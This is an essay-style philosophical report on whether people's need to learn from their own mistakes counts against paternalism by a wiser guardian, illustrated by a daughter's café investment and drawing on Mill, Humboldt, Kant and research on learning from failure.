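# Learning from one's own mistakes as an argument against paternalism by a wiser agent

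## The argument and the terms it needs

Paternalism is interference with a person for that person's own good. A common objection is that people learn to run their own lives by making mistakes and recovering from them, so someone who correctly foresees a mistake should often still let it happen. Parents know this objection well, and writers on law and government have used it against the state. It would apply just as much to a god or a machine with better judgment than any parent.

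Suppose Ana, who is 26, is about to put her savings into a café that a friend is opening. Her mother, who has run restaurants, has looked at the rent, the street and the menu. She thinks the café will fail, and she is right. She can also block the investment, because the savings are in an account from Ana's childhood and a large withdrawal still needs her signature. Should her mother sign?

### Paternalism, soft and hard

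In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin proposes three conditions. One person acts paternalistically towards another by doing something, or by leaving something undone, when

- this interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy,
- the other person has not consented to it, and
- the only motive is a belief that it will improve the other person's welfare, or otherwise promote his or her interests, values or good.

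If Ana's mother refuses to sign, and does so purely for Ana's sake, she meets all three.

The motive matters. Dworkin's 1972 paper *Paternalism* pointed out that pure cases of paternalism are hard to find. Motorcycle helmet laws look like one, but the Rhode Island Supreme Court upheld such a law on the ground that injured riders might end up living at public expense. If a mother refuses because she doesn't want her daughter to move back in with no money, her reason isn't purely paternalistic either, and the argument from learning does not answer it. We will therefore suppose that she is thinking only of Ana.

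The condition about interference is the hardest to pin down. Dworkin imagines a father who doubts that one of his children can handle money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to spend it in the child's interest. The child had no claim on the money, so it is hard to say what liberty the father took away. But the child can now never waste the inheritance and learn from doing so. Dworkin recommends choosing a definition to suit the problem. The problem here is learning, so it makes sense to count steering a person as well as stopping them. Paternalism here means interfering with or steering a person for that person's own good, without regard to his or her consent.

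Soft paternalism interferes only with choices that are not informed and voluntary. Hard paternalism also interferes with informed, voluntary choices. The usual illustration comes from John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century philosopher whose *On Liberty* is the classic attack on paternalism. A man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge, and nobody present speaks his language. A soft paternalist will hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, but must let him cross if he knows and still wants to. A hard paternalist may keep holding him back. In Ana's case, if the friend had hidden a clause in the lease, a soft paternalist could withhold the signature until Ana had read it. But if Ana has read the lease, seen the figures and heard her mother out, and simply thinks her mother is too gloomy, then stopping her is hard paternalism.

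Dworkin doubts that a mistake about the facts is enough to make a choice a case for soft paternalism. A patient who picks a medicine because of bad information, and stays ill, has not obviously failed to choose autonomously, though perhaps the choice was less than fully voluntary. Someone might still object that Ana's choice can't be informed, since she is wrong about what will happen. But if that were enough, soft paternalism would cover every factual mistake and leave little for hard paternalism.

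Soft paternalism, like hard paternalism, can prevent mistakes that people would learn from. Someone who signs a lease without reading it, and suffers the consequences, will probably read the next one. So if the argument from learning works at all, it also counts against some soft paternalism.

### Four meanings of autonomy

Defenders of the argument from learning usually put it in terms of autonomy. Feinberg (1983), in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, distinguished four meanings of the word. Autonomy can be the capacity to govern oneself, which comes in degrees. It can be the condition of actually governing oneself, which someone with the capacity may still lack, as Ana would if her mother controlled all her money. It can be an ideal of character, as when one might admire a person for having a mind of her own. Or it can be a right to govern oneself, which Feinberg modelled on the sovereignty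 of states and took to be absolute within its boundaries.

The argument from learning is about the capacity to form aims, judge options and act on one's own judgement, which could grow with practice. Personal sovereignty, by contrast, is a right to decide about one's own life whether or not one decides well, and it does not depend on practice. If Ana has that right at 26, she has it even if she would learn nothing from the café.

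This limits what she can claim from the argument. Feinberg contrasted sovereignty with home rule, which a state may grant to one of its regions and later take back. A guardian moved only by the argument from learning offers her something close to home rule, because her permission to make mistakes lasts only as long as she can learn from them.

### The argument in four premises

One of the fuller statements of the argument comes from an opponent. Pope (2002), in *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism*, calls it the argument from the developmental value of choice and tries to answer it. Among its supporters he lists the legal philosopher David Richards, who held that people reach mature autonomy partly by making and learning from their own mistakes, and the Victorian writer Herbert Spencer, who warned that shielding people from the effects of their folly would fill the world with fools.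 Mill's claim that faculties grow by use is in the background of most versions. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The capacity for autonomy is valuable.
2. This capacity develops through one's own mistakes (the developmental premise).
3. The guardian's intervention would prevent that development.
4. The loss of that development outweighs the harm that the guardian would avert (the weighing premise).

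Therefore the guardian should hold back.

On a strong reading of the developmental premise, the capacity grows *only* through mistakes. On a weaker reading, mistakes are the *best* way to acquire it, but there are others, such as instruction or watching other people fail. The choice of reading affects the weighing premise. If Ana could learn most of the same things by working in someone else's café for a year, then when her mother refuses to sign, she loses only the additional learning from running her own, and that has to be weighed against the whole of her savings.

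Pope illustrates the weighing premise with two extreme cases. In the first, borrowed from Mark Twain, a man carries a cat by the tail, gets a few scratches, and learns something lasting about cats. Pope would let him do it. In the second, a motorcyclist who rode without a helmet is now in a coma and will learn nothing from it. Ana's case, in which her savings are at stake, falls between these two.

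How well premise 1 supports the argument depends on why the capacity is valuable. If it is valuable only because people who have it choose well, then a guardian who chooses better and will always be there makes it unnecessary. Ana's mother will not always be there, so Ana has a practical need to become a good judge of investments. But if the guardian would never die or leave, a defender of the argument would have to say that the capacity is worth having for its own sake.

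The argument also appeals throughout to Ana's own good. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, divides objections to paternalism into those that point to its bad long-run results and those that appeal to a right of autonomy, which paternalism violates whatever its results. The argument from learning is of the first kind. A mother who accepts it signs the form because signing is better for Ana. Someone who believes in the right can reach the same conclusion whether or not Ana would learn anything. Pope quotes the philosopher Stanley Benn, who thought people could fairly resent Big Brother's intrusion even when he does know best.

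### What it means to assume a wiser guardian

In this report, a guardian is any agent that could prevent another person's mistakes and has better judgment than that person. Real parents and governments often don't have better judgment. It is included in the definition to set aside the most popular argument against paternalism, which is that people know their own interests best.

That argument was Mill's main one. As Dworkin reconstructs it, Mill starts from the claim that restraint needs a justification. If someone's conduct affects nobody else, only that person's own good could justify restraining it. But Mill thought compulsion either fails to advance a person's good or does more harm than it prevents, because ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than any outsider can, and care about them more. Critics attacked this last step. James Fitzjames Stephen, a contemporary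 of Mill's, complained that Mill had not proved it, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart later remarked that Mill had given the average person the psychology of a middle-aged man with settled desires. In his *Principles of Political Economy*, Mill himself allowed the presumption in favour of a person's own judgement only where that judgement rests on actual personal experience, which Ana lacks because she has never run a café.

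Pope treats the claim that people know best as usually, but not always, true. In Ana's case it is false by stipulation, so a defender of the argument from learning can't rely on it or suggest that the mother might be wrong about the café.

Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes two standards by which a guardian may think that someone is making a mistake. A physician who gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness because society at large thinks the patient's religion is false relies on an external standard, one that the patient rejects. The other standard is internal to the person. Ben-Moshe describes a man paralysed from the neck down in a riding accident who asks the doctors to disconnect his ventilator. Two years earlier he had told his wife that he would never prefer death to life with his family, whatever his physical condition. A doctor who hesitates over the request is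 judging it by values that the man himself has long held.

The argument from learning should use the internal standard. If Ana's mother merely thought that running a café was beneath her daughter, Ana could reject that standard and deny that she had made a mistake to learn from. So suppose that Ana wants what most investors want, a business that survives and pays her back. The investment is then a mistake by her own standard, and she will call it one when the café closes.

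The mother may be right about cafés and still have no idea whether failure would leave Ana shrewder or just poorer, and premises 3 and 4 depend on that question. A guardian who was wiser about this too could work out, case by case, when to hold back. The argument from learning would give such a guardian another factor to consider, but no reason to distrust their own judgement.

### From advice to rescue

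Ana's mother has more options than signing and refusing to sign:

- **Advising:** she goes through the figures with Ana and explains how restaurants make and lose money.
- **Warning:** she tells Ana outright that the café will fail.
- **Nudging:** she helps to draft the agreement with the friend, so that the money goes in by quarterly instalments unless Ana asks to pay it all at once.
- **Blocking:** she refuses to sign.
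- **Rescuing:** she signs, lets the café fail, and then replaces the savings.

Premise 3, the claim that the intervention would prevent Ana's development, is weakest for advice. Grill (2012), in *Paternalism*, follows Mill in holding that reasoned argument normally influences people without interfering with them. *Authors of Our Own Lives*, an article on behavioural policy, goes further and argues that education free of manipulation enhances autonomy because it helps people to reason better. After an hour with the figures, Ana still has to decide, but she has more information. Advice could still prevent a daughter's development if she has found her mother right so often that she stops thinking and does as she is told. Warnings carry more of that risk than explanations do, since a bare verdict gives Ana nothing to reason about. A warning with a threat attached ("and don't come to me for the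 rent") also imposes a cost on the choice, and Grill sees no clear distinction between imposing costs and preventing a choice outright.

The mother should not stay silent to make the lesson sharper, either. Dworkin's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that omissions can be paternalistic, and it gives withholding information that a person has a right to as a clear case. If Ana has a right to know what her mother knows, then staying silent to teach her a lesson is itself paternalism.

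Nudges are gentler than a refusal to sign, yet premise 3 can be quite plausible for them. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who introduced the term, defined a nudge as any feature of the way a choice is presented that predictably changes what people do without forbidding anything or much altering the incentives. Many nudges work because people tend to stay with the default option. Dworkin asks whether people who stay with a good default ever learn to correct that tendency, and suspects that the good result reinforces it. If Ana paid in instalments, she might lose only a quarter of her savings and not learn why she kept the rest. But instalments would also let her see the first quarter's takings before the second payment fell due. How much learning a nudge prevents therefore depends on the particular nudge, and more forceful interventions don't necessarily prevent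 more learning.

Premise 3 is most plausible for blocking, since without the signature Ana never makes the mistake. Even then, missing a single lesson is different from failing to develop the capacity as a whole. Pope finds it implausible that preventing people from blowing their life savings would damage their development as autonomous persons, because they can still make a wide range of other mistakes. That seems right about a mother who refuses once, but much less convincing about one who refuses every time Ana is wrong, and a guardian who is reliably wiser will have many occasions to refuse. Pope discusses a robot, imagined by the philosopher Richard Arneson, that would guide people towards whatever was best for them, and he accepts that protection so complete would stunt them.

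With rescue, Ana makes the choice and watches it fail. Her mother only removes the loss, so a mistake that might have been ruinous becomes recoverable, and Ana still has the means, health and time to choose differently. If Ana agrees to take the money, the rescue is not paternalism, because she has consented. In a rescue, Premise 3 holds only to the extent that the loss itself teaches, as Spencer evidently believed. But if Ana knows from the start that her mother will replace the savings, she may take less care over the investment.

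## When people learn from their errors

The developmental premise is partly the psychological claim that people who make a mistake will notice it, work out what went wrong and choose better next time, but any of these steps can fail.

### Mistakes, bad luck and lost gambles

Suppose Ana's mother signs, and the café closes after a year. What Ana ought to learn depends on why it closed.

In one version, the rent was higher than the trade on that street could cover, and the figures Ana had read showed this. She made a mistake, because given what she knew or could easily have found out, a different choice would have served her own aims better. The lesson is to compare the rent with the likely takings before investing. But she could just as easily decide that her friend was a bad manager, and invest with somebody else in a café whose rent is just as high.

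In another version, the café was a sound business until a burst water main closed the street for four months. Ana might learn something about insurance from this bad luck, but it gives her no reason to change how she judges businesses. If she concludes that she is hopeless with money and leaves every later decision to her mother, the failure will have reduced her capacity for autonomy.

Or suppose that Ana had invested only a tenth of her savings, knowing that the café had one chance in three of surviving and that she would get back five times her stake if it did. On average, that bet returns about 1.7 times the stake, and she could afford to lose it. The gamble was reasonable even though it lost, so she should take the next one on the same terms, but someone who has just lost the money may well swear off investing instead.

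Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021), in *Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing*, similarly distinguish a failure, a bad outcome, from an error, an action that may or may not lead to one. They add that some scholars count something as an error only if it comes with the feeling "I should have known better". Ana could rightly feel that about the rent, but not about the water main.

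A mistake can also turn out well. If the overpriced café survives because its only competitor shuts down, Ana gets her money back and may conclude that leases don't matter much.

Even when the café closes, the closure is weak evidence about Ana's judgment. Suppose 80 percent of unsound cafés close early and 30 percent of sound ones do. If she thought beforehand that hers was equally likely to be sound or unsound, the closure should raise her estimate that it was unsound from 50 to about 73 percent. To be more certain, she has to find out why it closed, and for this she needs the café's books and either some knowledge of the trade or someone who can explain them to her.

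### Kind and wicked environments

People are most likely to learn from an error when

- they get feedback on it, soon enough to remember how they made the choice,
- they can trace the result to the choice,
- they pay attention to it,
- the mistake is recoverable, and
- a similar choice comes up again.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about intuitive judgment. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying its flaws, while Klein had studied people who judge well under pressure, such as fire commanders. But in their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they concluded that the quality of an intuitive judgment depends on how predictable the environment is and on whether the person has had the opportunity to learn its regularities. A person's confidence in a judgment is a poor guide to its quality. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer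 training in the Israeli army, statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he went on feeling that he understood each candidate.

An uncertain environment can still have regularities that people can learn. *Expertise*, a set of course notes on Kahneman and Klein's work, gives poker as an example and contrasts it with the stock market, where prices should already reflect any public information. A poker player who makes a good bet and loses can make similar bets hundreds of times and see that they pay on average, but Ana has only one set of savings and can't repeat her decision that way.

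The psychologist Robin Hogarth called learning environments "kind" if they give accurate and timely feedback, and "wicked" if the feedback is missing or misleading. In his example of a wicked environment, a physician in a New York hospital in the early twentieth century was known for diagnosing typhoid very early. He examined patients by feeling their tongues, and his forecasts always came true because he was carrying the infection from patient to patient on his hands. *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* more generally defines an environment as kind when the information people learn from closely matches the information they will face when they apply what they learned, and wicked when the two don't match.

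Everyday choices differ a great deal in this respect:

| | Cooking a new dish | Investing in a café | Choosing a pension | Choosing a spouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the result | An hour | A year or two | Decades | Years |
| Tracing the result to the choice | Usually easy | Possible, with the books | Hard, because markets and inflation matter too | Hard, because both people change |
| Recovering from a mistake | Almost always possible | Depends on the share of savings at stake | Difficult near retirement | Possible, often at a high cost |
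| Facing a similar choice again | The next day | Perhaps | A few times at most | Seldom |

The feedback on pension decisions is misleading as well as slow, which makes them wicked in Hogarth's sense. Someone who saves too little has more money to spend every month for thirty years, so the mistake looks like a good decision for most of her life. Marriage gives plenty of feedback, but mostly about the marriage itself rather than the choice of spouse. A man who is unhappy in his marriage doesn't know how he would have fared with anyone else, so he can't easily tell whether he chose badly or would have been unhappy with most people.

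Facing the same choice repeatedly is not enough by itself to make people learn from their errors. In *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, Raoelison and De Neys (2019) gave people 50 versions of a puzzle about a bat and a ball. Together they cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much is the ball? Ten cents comes to mind first, but the answer is five. Some of the 50 versions were controls without this trap. Most participants' answers stayed biased throughout, even after they deliberated. The few who learned to correct themselves could apply the solution immediately.

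### Whether people pay attention to failure

People may ignore feedback even when it is immediate and clear. *Not Learning From Failure* (Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach, 2019) reported five studies with 1,674 participants in total. Participants answered questions with two possible answers, and the researchers told them whether they were right, so "incorrect" revealed the right answer as surely as "correct" did. A later test measured what participants had learned.

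In one of these studies, over 300 American telemarketers answered questions such as whether poor customer service costs US companies about $60 billion or $90 billion a year. According to Chicago Booth, Fishbach's business school, those who received success feedback got 62 percent right on the later test, and those who received failure feedback got 48 percent, which is no better than guessing. In a version about symbols from an invented script, the scores were 80 percent after success feedback and 59 percent after failure feedback. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach think that people stop paying attention when they fail because failure threatens their self-esteem. In support of this, they found that people who had just failed remembered fewer of their own answers than people who had received no feedback.

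Keith and colleagues reran the symbol task and found the same effect. Participants got 88 percent right after success and 52 percent after failure, a very large difference of 1.23 standard deviations.

But the task may exaggerate the difference. *Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)* points out a problem with the scoring. The first round might ask which of two symbols stands for an animal, and the second which stands for a non-living object. A participant who picks the left-hand symbol as the animal, ignores the feedback and sticks to her answer will pick the right-hand symbol as the object. This counts as a correct answer if her feedback was "correct", and as a wrong one if it was "incorrect". So people who learn nothing but answer consistently get full marks after success and none after failure. The gap of 88 to 52 percent would appear if, in both groups, 40 percent of people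 learned from the feedback, 36 percent ignored it and answered consistently, and 24 percent guessed. The commentary also describes an experiment that reproduced the effect without giving anyone feedback.

In *Reply to "A Tendency to Answer Consistently Can Generate Apparent Failures to Learn From Failure"*, Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach accept that consistency explains the results of some tasks. They deny that it explains those of their original task because, for that to be true, people would have to assume that they should stick to their first intuition instead of updating it. The test scores alone can't settle this. The memory result is harder to explain away because it doesn't depend on how the second round is scored, and it suggests that some people stop paying attention after failing.

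Small changes to a task can shrink the gap between how much people learn from success and from failure. In one experiment, Keith and colleagues told half the participants that they would earn 50 cents for each correct test answer, and the other half that they had $2 and would lose 50 cents for each wrong one. The payments were identical, but the gap fell from 1.23 standard deviations in the first group to 0.26 in the second, where it was no longer statistically significant. In a second experiment, showing people the correct answer after the feedback reduced the gap from 0.71 to 0.31. That reduction is less certain, because it was statistically significant only after adjusting for participants' personalities and attitudes to error. People did not learn more from failure than from success in either experiment.

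Ana could lose money she already has, so the version with losses is closer to her case. In an earlier paper, *The More Severe the Merrier*, Keith and two colleagues reported that more severe consequences stimulate learning from errors. If so, two of the conditions can conflict, because a loss large enough to hold Ana's attention may also be too large for her to recover from.

Outside the laboratory, people often avoid bad news about their choices. *You Think Failure is Hard?*, a review of this research by Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach, cites evidence that investors check their finances less when the stock market falls. In one study, investors with as many failed investments as successful ones paid less attention to the failures and grew overconfident. People also seldom ask themselves what they could have done differently. When researchers asked college students how satisfied they were with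 a task they had just finished, only 18 percent considered this without being prompted.

Beginners seem to take failure worse than experienced people do. The same review describes students who received negative feedback on their recycling habits. Members of an environmental club became more likely to donate to environmental causes afterward, while the average student donated less. Ana is new to investing, so one bad result might put her off for years. In *Three Strikes and Who is Out?*, Johansson, Savi and colleagues (2026) used the practice records of more than 200,000 primary-school pupils to study how children differ in quitting after repeated errors.

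### Errors followed by correction

The results support the argument from learning much better when somebody corrects the error. People usually remember a correct answer better if they first gave a wrong one, as long as they receive the correction. Early learning theorists such as B. F. Skinner assumed that making errors would entrench them, but Janet Metcalfe and colleagues (2024) conclude in the *British Journal of Educational Psychology* that experiments have not borne this out. Metcalfe had already reviewed this research in her 2017 article *Learning from Errors*.

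Surprisingly, people are more likely to correct errors they made with high confidence than those they made with low confidence, which psychologists call the hypercorrection effect. In a typical experiment, participants answer questions, rate their confidence, see the correct answers and later retake the test. A likely explanation is that people pay more attention when they are surprised to be wrong. *Two Failures to Replicate the Derring Effect* lists this among several ways errors can improve memory, but also cites a dissenting paper by Griffiths and Higham. Its own two experiments failed to replicate a related finding, that people remember an answer better after deliberately giving a wrong one.

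Ana is confident about the café, so when it closes she may be unusually ready to learn. But the participants in these experiments saw the correct answer, whereas Ana will learn from the closure only that something went wrong. She might never find out that the rent was the problem unless her mother, or someone else who understands restaurants, goes through the books with her.

Manu Kapur, a learning scientist at ETH Zurich, has built a teaching method around a similar idea, which he calls productive failure. Students first try to solve a hard problem about a concept they haven't been taught. They usually don't find the standard solution. A teacher then explains the concept, building on what they tried. According to the World Economic Forum (2021), Kapur advises puzzling over a specific problem before exploring the principles behind it.

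Sinha and Kapur (2021), in *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works*, pooled 53 studies with 166 comparisons between students who tried problems first and students who had the instruction first. Trying problems first had a statistically significant, moderate advantage, which was larger when teachers closely followed the principles of productive failure. Sinha told Tech & Learning, an education magazine, that trying problems first had about twice the effect of a year with an outstanding teacher, and that the effect was about three times as strong when teachers followed those principles. Kapur invented productive failure, so an independent meta-analysis would be welcome.

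His group has also tried it in a course at ETH Zurich, where students could attempt such problems before five key lectures each semester. About 60 percent chose to. The course's average pass rate had been 55 percent, and the rate among those who attempted the problems was 20 percent higher. But students who do optional mathematics before a lecture would probably have done better anyway.

All the students in the meta-analysis received instruction and worked on problems, and only the order differed. The corresponding choice for Ana's mother is whether to explain restaurant finances before or after Ana tries to plan a café. If the results carry over, her mother should let Ana draw up the whole plan, get it wrong, and then go through it with her. Ana would make her mistakes on paper and still have her savings. So this research supports letting people make errors in practice exercises much more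 than it supports letting them make errors that cause real losses.

Ana's mother might not even have to keep quiet while Ana was drawing up the plan. *From problem-solving to sensemaking* (2021), a meta-analysis of 118 comparisons from 33 articles, examined among other things whether getting help during a first attempt affects how much students learn. The difference was not significant (−0.08 standard deviations, 95 percent confidence interval −0.20 to 0.04). At least in classrooms, a few hints don't seem to reduce what students learn, which weakens premise 3 for a guardian who only gives hints.

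### Other people's mistakes

Ana might learn as much from a stranger's failed café as from her own. In one of Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach's experiments, half the participants answered questions themselves and half watched someone else answer and get feedback. Those who answered again learned less from failure than from success, but those who watched learned equally well from both, presumably because the other person's failure did not threaten their self-esteem.

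Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach note in their review that learning from other people's experience is often worse than learning from one's own, because it is less emotionally involving. Someone who watches a stranger lose $40,000 will probably remember the loss less vividly than the stranger does.

Learners also hear about few of other people's failures. *Hidden failures* (Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach, 2020) reports five studies in which 1,238 people were reluctant to share their failures, even when a failure contained more information than a success. Ana will hear more about cafés that did well than about cafés that closed. Her mother could correct this by telling her about the worst years of her own restaurants, if she is willing.

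Ana can learn a great deal about rents and menus from other people's failures, but less about herself. She may be too quick to trust friends, or too proud to close a business that is losing money, and the clearest evidence of this will come from her own choices. This is probably the best reason to think her own mistakes matter more than other people's. However, people often draw the wrong conclusions about themselves from failure. According to the same review, many infer that they lack the ability to succeed, or that they never really cared about the goal.

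These results fit badly with the strong reading of the developmental premise, that people learn *only* through their mistakes. The participants learned from their successes and from other people's failures, often at least as well as from their own errors. The weaker reading, that people learn *best* through their mistakes, may still be true in some areas, including self-knowledge.

### From school tasks to life choices

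In classrooms and laboratories, teachers and researchers deliberately arrange for feedback to come quickly, for a wrong answer to do little or no harm, and for similar questions to follow. Choices about money, work or marriage may lack any of these features, so studies of schoolwork are a poor guide to how much people learn from such choices. They are a better guide to how people learn to cook or keep a weekly budget, where the conditions are similar. Another limitation is that the studies in the productive-failure meta-analysis were about science, technology, engineering and mathematics, where a teacher can usually say what the right answer is.

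The discouraging experiments don't transfer easily either. A participant who picks the wrong one of two unfamiliar symbols has only made an unlucky guess. Keith and colleagues acknowledge this about their own experiments, and doubt that anonymous online workers, playing for two dollars at most, felt much sense of failure. They think managers and students who were confident in their decisions would be more motivated to learn from being wrong. So the experiments don't show that Ana would ignore the lesson of a failed café.

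These experiments measured whether people remembered answers or understood a concept in a particular subject, not their capacity for autonomy. Ana might learn to understand leases perfectly and be no better at deciding what she wants from her working life. A direct test of the developmental premise would compare people whose guardians let them make mistakes with similar people whose guardians didn't, and follow both groups for years. Research on overprotective parents comes closer to this than any experiment with symbols.

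Business decisions lie somewhere between chess and the stock market in predictability. In a joint interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein said that most corporate decisions are not highly predictable but are well above the level at which experience is useless, so the intuitions of experienced businesspeople are worth something. Kahneman was warier and would trust experts' intuitions only about things they had dealt with many times, as surgeons have with a particular operation. Ana's mother, who has run restaurants for years, might pass that test, but Ana would not after one failed café.

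## Whether autonomy requires making mistakes

The experiments on learning from errors leave open whether autonomy itself depends on mistakes. Defenders of the argument from learning can call on three older authors here: Mill, the Prussian statesman and scholar Wilhelm von Humboldt, and the German philosopher Immanuel Kant. All three thought that constant guidance keeps people weak, but readers can find three different claims in their work:

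- autonomy requires practice in choosing,
- autonomy requires choices that really are one's own to make, and
- autonomy requires actual mistakes.

Autonomy might require practice at choosing, choices of one's own, or mistakes. These are easy to confuse because people who practise choosing usually make mistakes, but they have different implications for Ana's mother. If Ana needs practice, her mother could leave her most decisions and still refuse to sign for the café. If Ana needs choices of her own, her mother has a reason to sign whether or not the café fails. If Ana needs to make mistakes, her mother should hope the café fails.

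### Practice in choosing

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill gave three reasons for not simply following custom. Other people's experience may be too narrow, or they may have misread it. They may have read it correctly, but it may not suit this particular person. And even if a custom is both good and suitable, someone who follows it only because it is the custom gets no practice in working out what is best, or in wanting it. Mill thought this practice mattered because "the mental and moral, like the muscular powers, are improved only by being used."

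The point about practice matters most when the guardian is wiser, because it holds even if the guardian is right. Mill granted that others might guide someone along a good path and keep him "out of harm's way", but asked what that person's worth as a human being would be.

He also listed what people use when they choose their own plan of life: observation to see, judgment to foresee, activity to gather what they need for the decision, discrimination to decide, and self-control to stick to the decision. Ana would use all of these if she read the lease, forecast the takings and picked a café that survived, so she would not have to choose wrongly to exercise them. The comparison with muscles suggests the same, since people can get stronger by lifting weights without ever dropping one.

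Mill also thought that people can rely on what others have learned. He called it absurd to live as if nobody had learned anything before, and he wanted the young to learn the established results of human experience. But adults have to decide for themselves which of those results fit their own circumstances and character. Ana can therefore take her mother's word for what restaurants usually pay in rent, as long as she judges for herself what this means for the café.

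Mill came closer to valuing mistakes when he called for "experiments of living", in which people try out different ways of life at their own risk. Some of these experiments will fail. But he valued the experiments because they show which ways of life are worth copying, and people can learn that by watching others.

Later in the book, Mill applied the idea of practice to government. Cohen-Almagor, in *Between Autonomy and State Regulation*, quotes his view that citizens should manage their own affairs as a means to their "mental education", because doing so exercises their judgment and familiarizes them with the subjects involved. However, Cohen-Almagor argues that Mill's examples allow far more interference than his principles suggest. On this reading, Mill was willing to let the state prevent premature marriages and discourage divorce by mutual consent. These are among the most important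 choices people make, so he can't have thought that the value of practice was always enough to rule out interference.

Andre and Velasquez, in *For Your Own Good* (1991), report a modern version of the claim, that people acquire and improve the ability to choose well only through practice. This version also leaves out mistakes. Where they discuss learning from a mistake, they use it to defend paternalism. They write that an accident would probably persuade a reluctant motorcyclist to start using a helmet, so a helmet law protects his future self from his present foolishness.

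Humboldt was more concerned with what happens to people who get too little practice. According to *Raico on Wilhelm von Humboldt*, he wrote *The Limits of State Action* (*The Sphere and Duties of Government* in an older translation) in 1792 for a friend, Karl von Dalberg, who supported the "enlightened" state paternalism then common in Germany. In the chapter *Of the Individual Man*, Humboldt declared that the true end of human beings is the fullest and most harmonious development of their powers, and that freedom is indispensable to it.

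In *The Sphere and Duties of Government*, Humboldt therefore opposed nearly everything a state might do for its citizens' welfare, from poor laws to the encouragement of farming, except keeping them safe. He argued that such care weakens people. A man who often follows other people's directions gradually gives up what initiative he has left. He stops worrying about what others have taken charge of, and thinks he has done enough when he does as they say. If things go wrong, he blames whoever put him in that position. He also does less for his neighbours, because he expects the state to look after them too. And if help fails to arrive in an emergency, he is worse off than someone who has always had to manage alone.

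Humboldt admitted that without the state's care people would often fall into misfortune, "whether through their own fault and inadvertence or not". He accepted this because he thought struggling with difficulties trains the mind and the character. But an investor whose café closes because of a burst water main faces much the same difficulties as one who misjudged the rent. If Humboldt was right, people need difficulties to train them, but those difficulties don't have to begin with a mistake.

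Neither Humboldt nor Mill offered much evidence. Humboldt thought the loss of energy under state care scarcely needed proving, and Mill relied on a comparison with muscles. People plausibly get better at choosing by doing it, since this is true of most skills. It is less obvious that they get better at choosing in general, rather than at particular kinds of choice.

### Choices of one's own

Someone can get plenty of practice at making decisions without being in charge of anything. Suppose a father asks his adult son to plan each month how to spend the son's wages, then quietly spends them according to his own plan instead. The son may become an excellent planner, but he has only what Feinberg called the capacity to govern oneself, not the condition of actually doing so.

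Humboldt held that whatever people do without choosing it freely, or only under instruction, remains foreign to them, and they do it mechanically. He thought people regard what they do as more their own than what they possess, so the labourer who tends a garden is perhaps more truly its owner than the idler who eats the fruit. Mill similarly thought people have a character only if their desires and impulses are their own. On both views, the choice has to be the person's own but doesn't have to be wrong.

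Humboldt was unusual in thinking that even advice could keep people from working things out for themselves. He complained that a state that teaches its citizens announces the best course and then urges it on them by law, rewards or merely argument. He thought the best teaching lays out all the possible solutions or, better still, describes all the obstacles, so that people can find their own solution. On this view, Ana's mother would explain only the rent, the street and the menu. This seems too strict. If Ana asks whether her mother thinks the café will fail, her mother should tell her, and Ana can still make up her own mind.

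He also mentioned an objection to his whole position, which he promised to answer later. The objection is that when a task is important, getting it done matters more than whether the person doing it learns from it. A country needs its fields well tilled, even if its farmers are less skilled than they might be. This objection is strong where other people depend on the result, but it is weaker in Ana's case, because nobody will go hungry if her café closes.

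### Kant's walking cart

Kant came closest to saying that people need mistakes. In his 1784 essay *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?*, he defined minority as the inability to use one's own understanding without direction from someone else. He wrote that many adults remain minors all their lives because it is comfortable. They rely on a book for their understanding, a spiritual adviser for their conscience and a doctor for their diet.

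Kant compared people under the control of guardians to toddlers kept in a walking cart, a wheeled frame that holds them upright. The guardians warn them of the dangers of walking alone. Kant thought the danger was not so great, because "by a few falls they would eventually learn to walk". But he added that a fall makes people timid and usually frightens them away from trying again. So he didn't think that falling would reliably teach anyone, and research on how beginners react to failure suggests he was right to be cautious.

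Kant's *On Education* (1803) discusses how toddlers learn to walk. Kant considered walking carts and leading-strings (straps adults used to hold a child up) unnecessary, and he thought leading-strings were also harmful. He pointed out that no one has ever failed to walk for lack of instruction. He thought an occasional fall does children no harm and helps them find their balance sooner and learn to fall without hurting themselves.

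Yet Kant wanted parents to put down a woollen rug to keep splinters out of a child's hands and soften falls. He was less keen on the wide-brimmed bonnets that protected a child's face, because he thought a child should learn to steady itself with its hands. He believed that the more such devices people use, the more they depend on them. The rug and the bonnet both reduce harm, but the bonnet also replaces a skill the child could learn.

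These passages give falls a part in learning, but falls that help children find their balance *sooner* support only the weaker reading of the developmental premise, on which mistakes are a good way to learn but not the only one. In the essay, the cart keeps people from walking. Kant explained that a person in lifelong minority really can't use his own understanding, because nobody ever let him try. Someone who climbed out of the cart and found his balance at once would be as free of his guardians as someone who fell five times first.

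In a footnote to *Religion within the Limits of Bare Reason*, Kant more clearly treated mistakes as a drawback of freedom. He objected to people who say that a nation, a landowner's serfs or humanity in general is not yet ripe for freedom. He argued that nobody can become ripe for freedom without already being free, because people develop their reason only through their own efforts. He accepted that their first attempts would be clumsy and would usually leave them in more pain and danger than when someone else gave them orders and looked after them, but he thought this was worth putting up with.

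Kant accepted that circumstances might force rulers to postpone their subjects' freedom, even for a long time. But he rejected the principle that subjects are unfit for freedom and that rulers may therefore withhold it indefinitely. Ana's mother could likewise say "not yet" about the café. But if she says it about every large decision, her refusals may be why Ana isn't ready.

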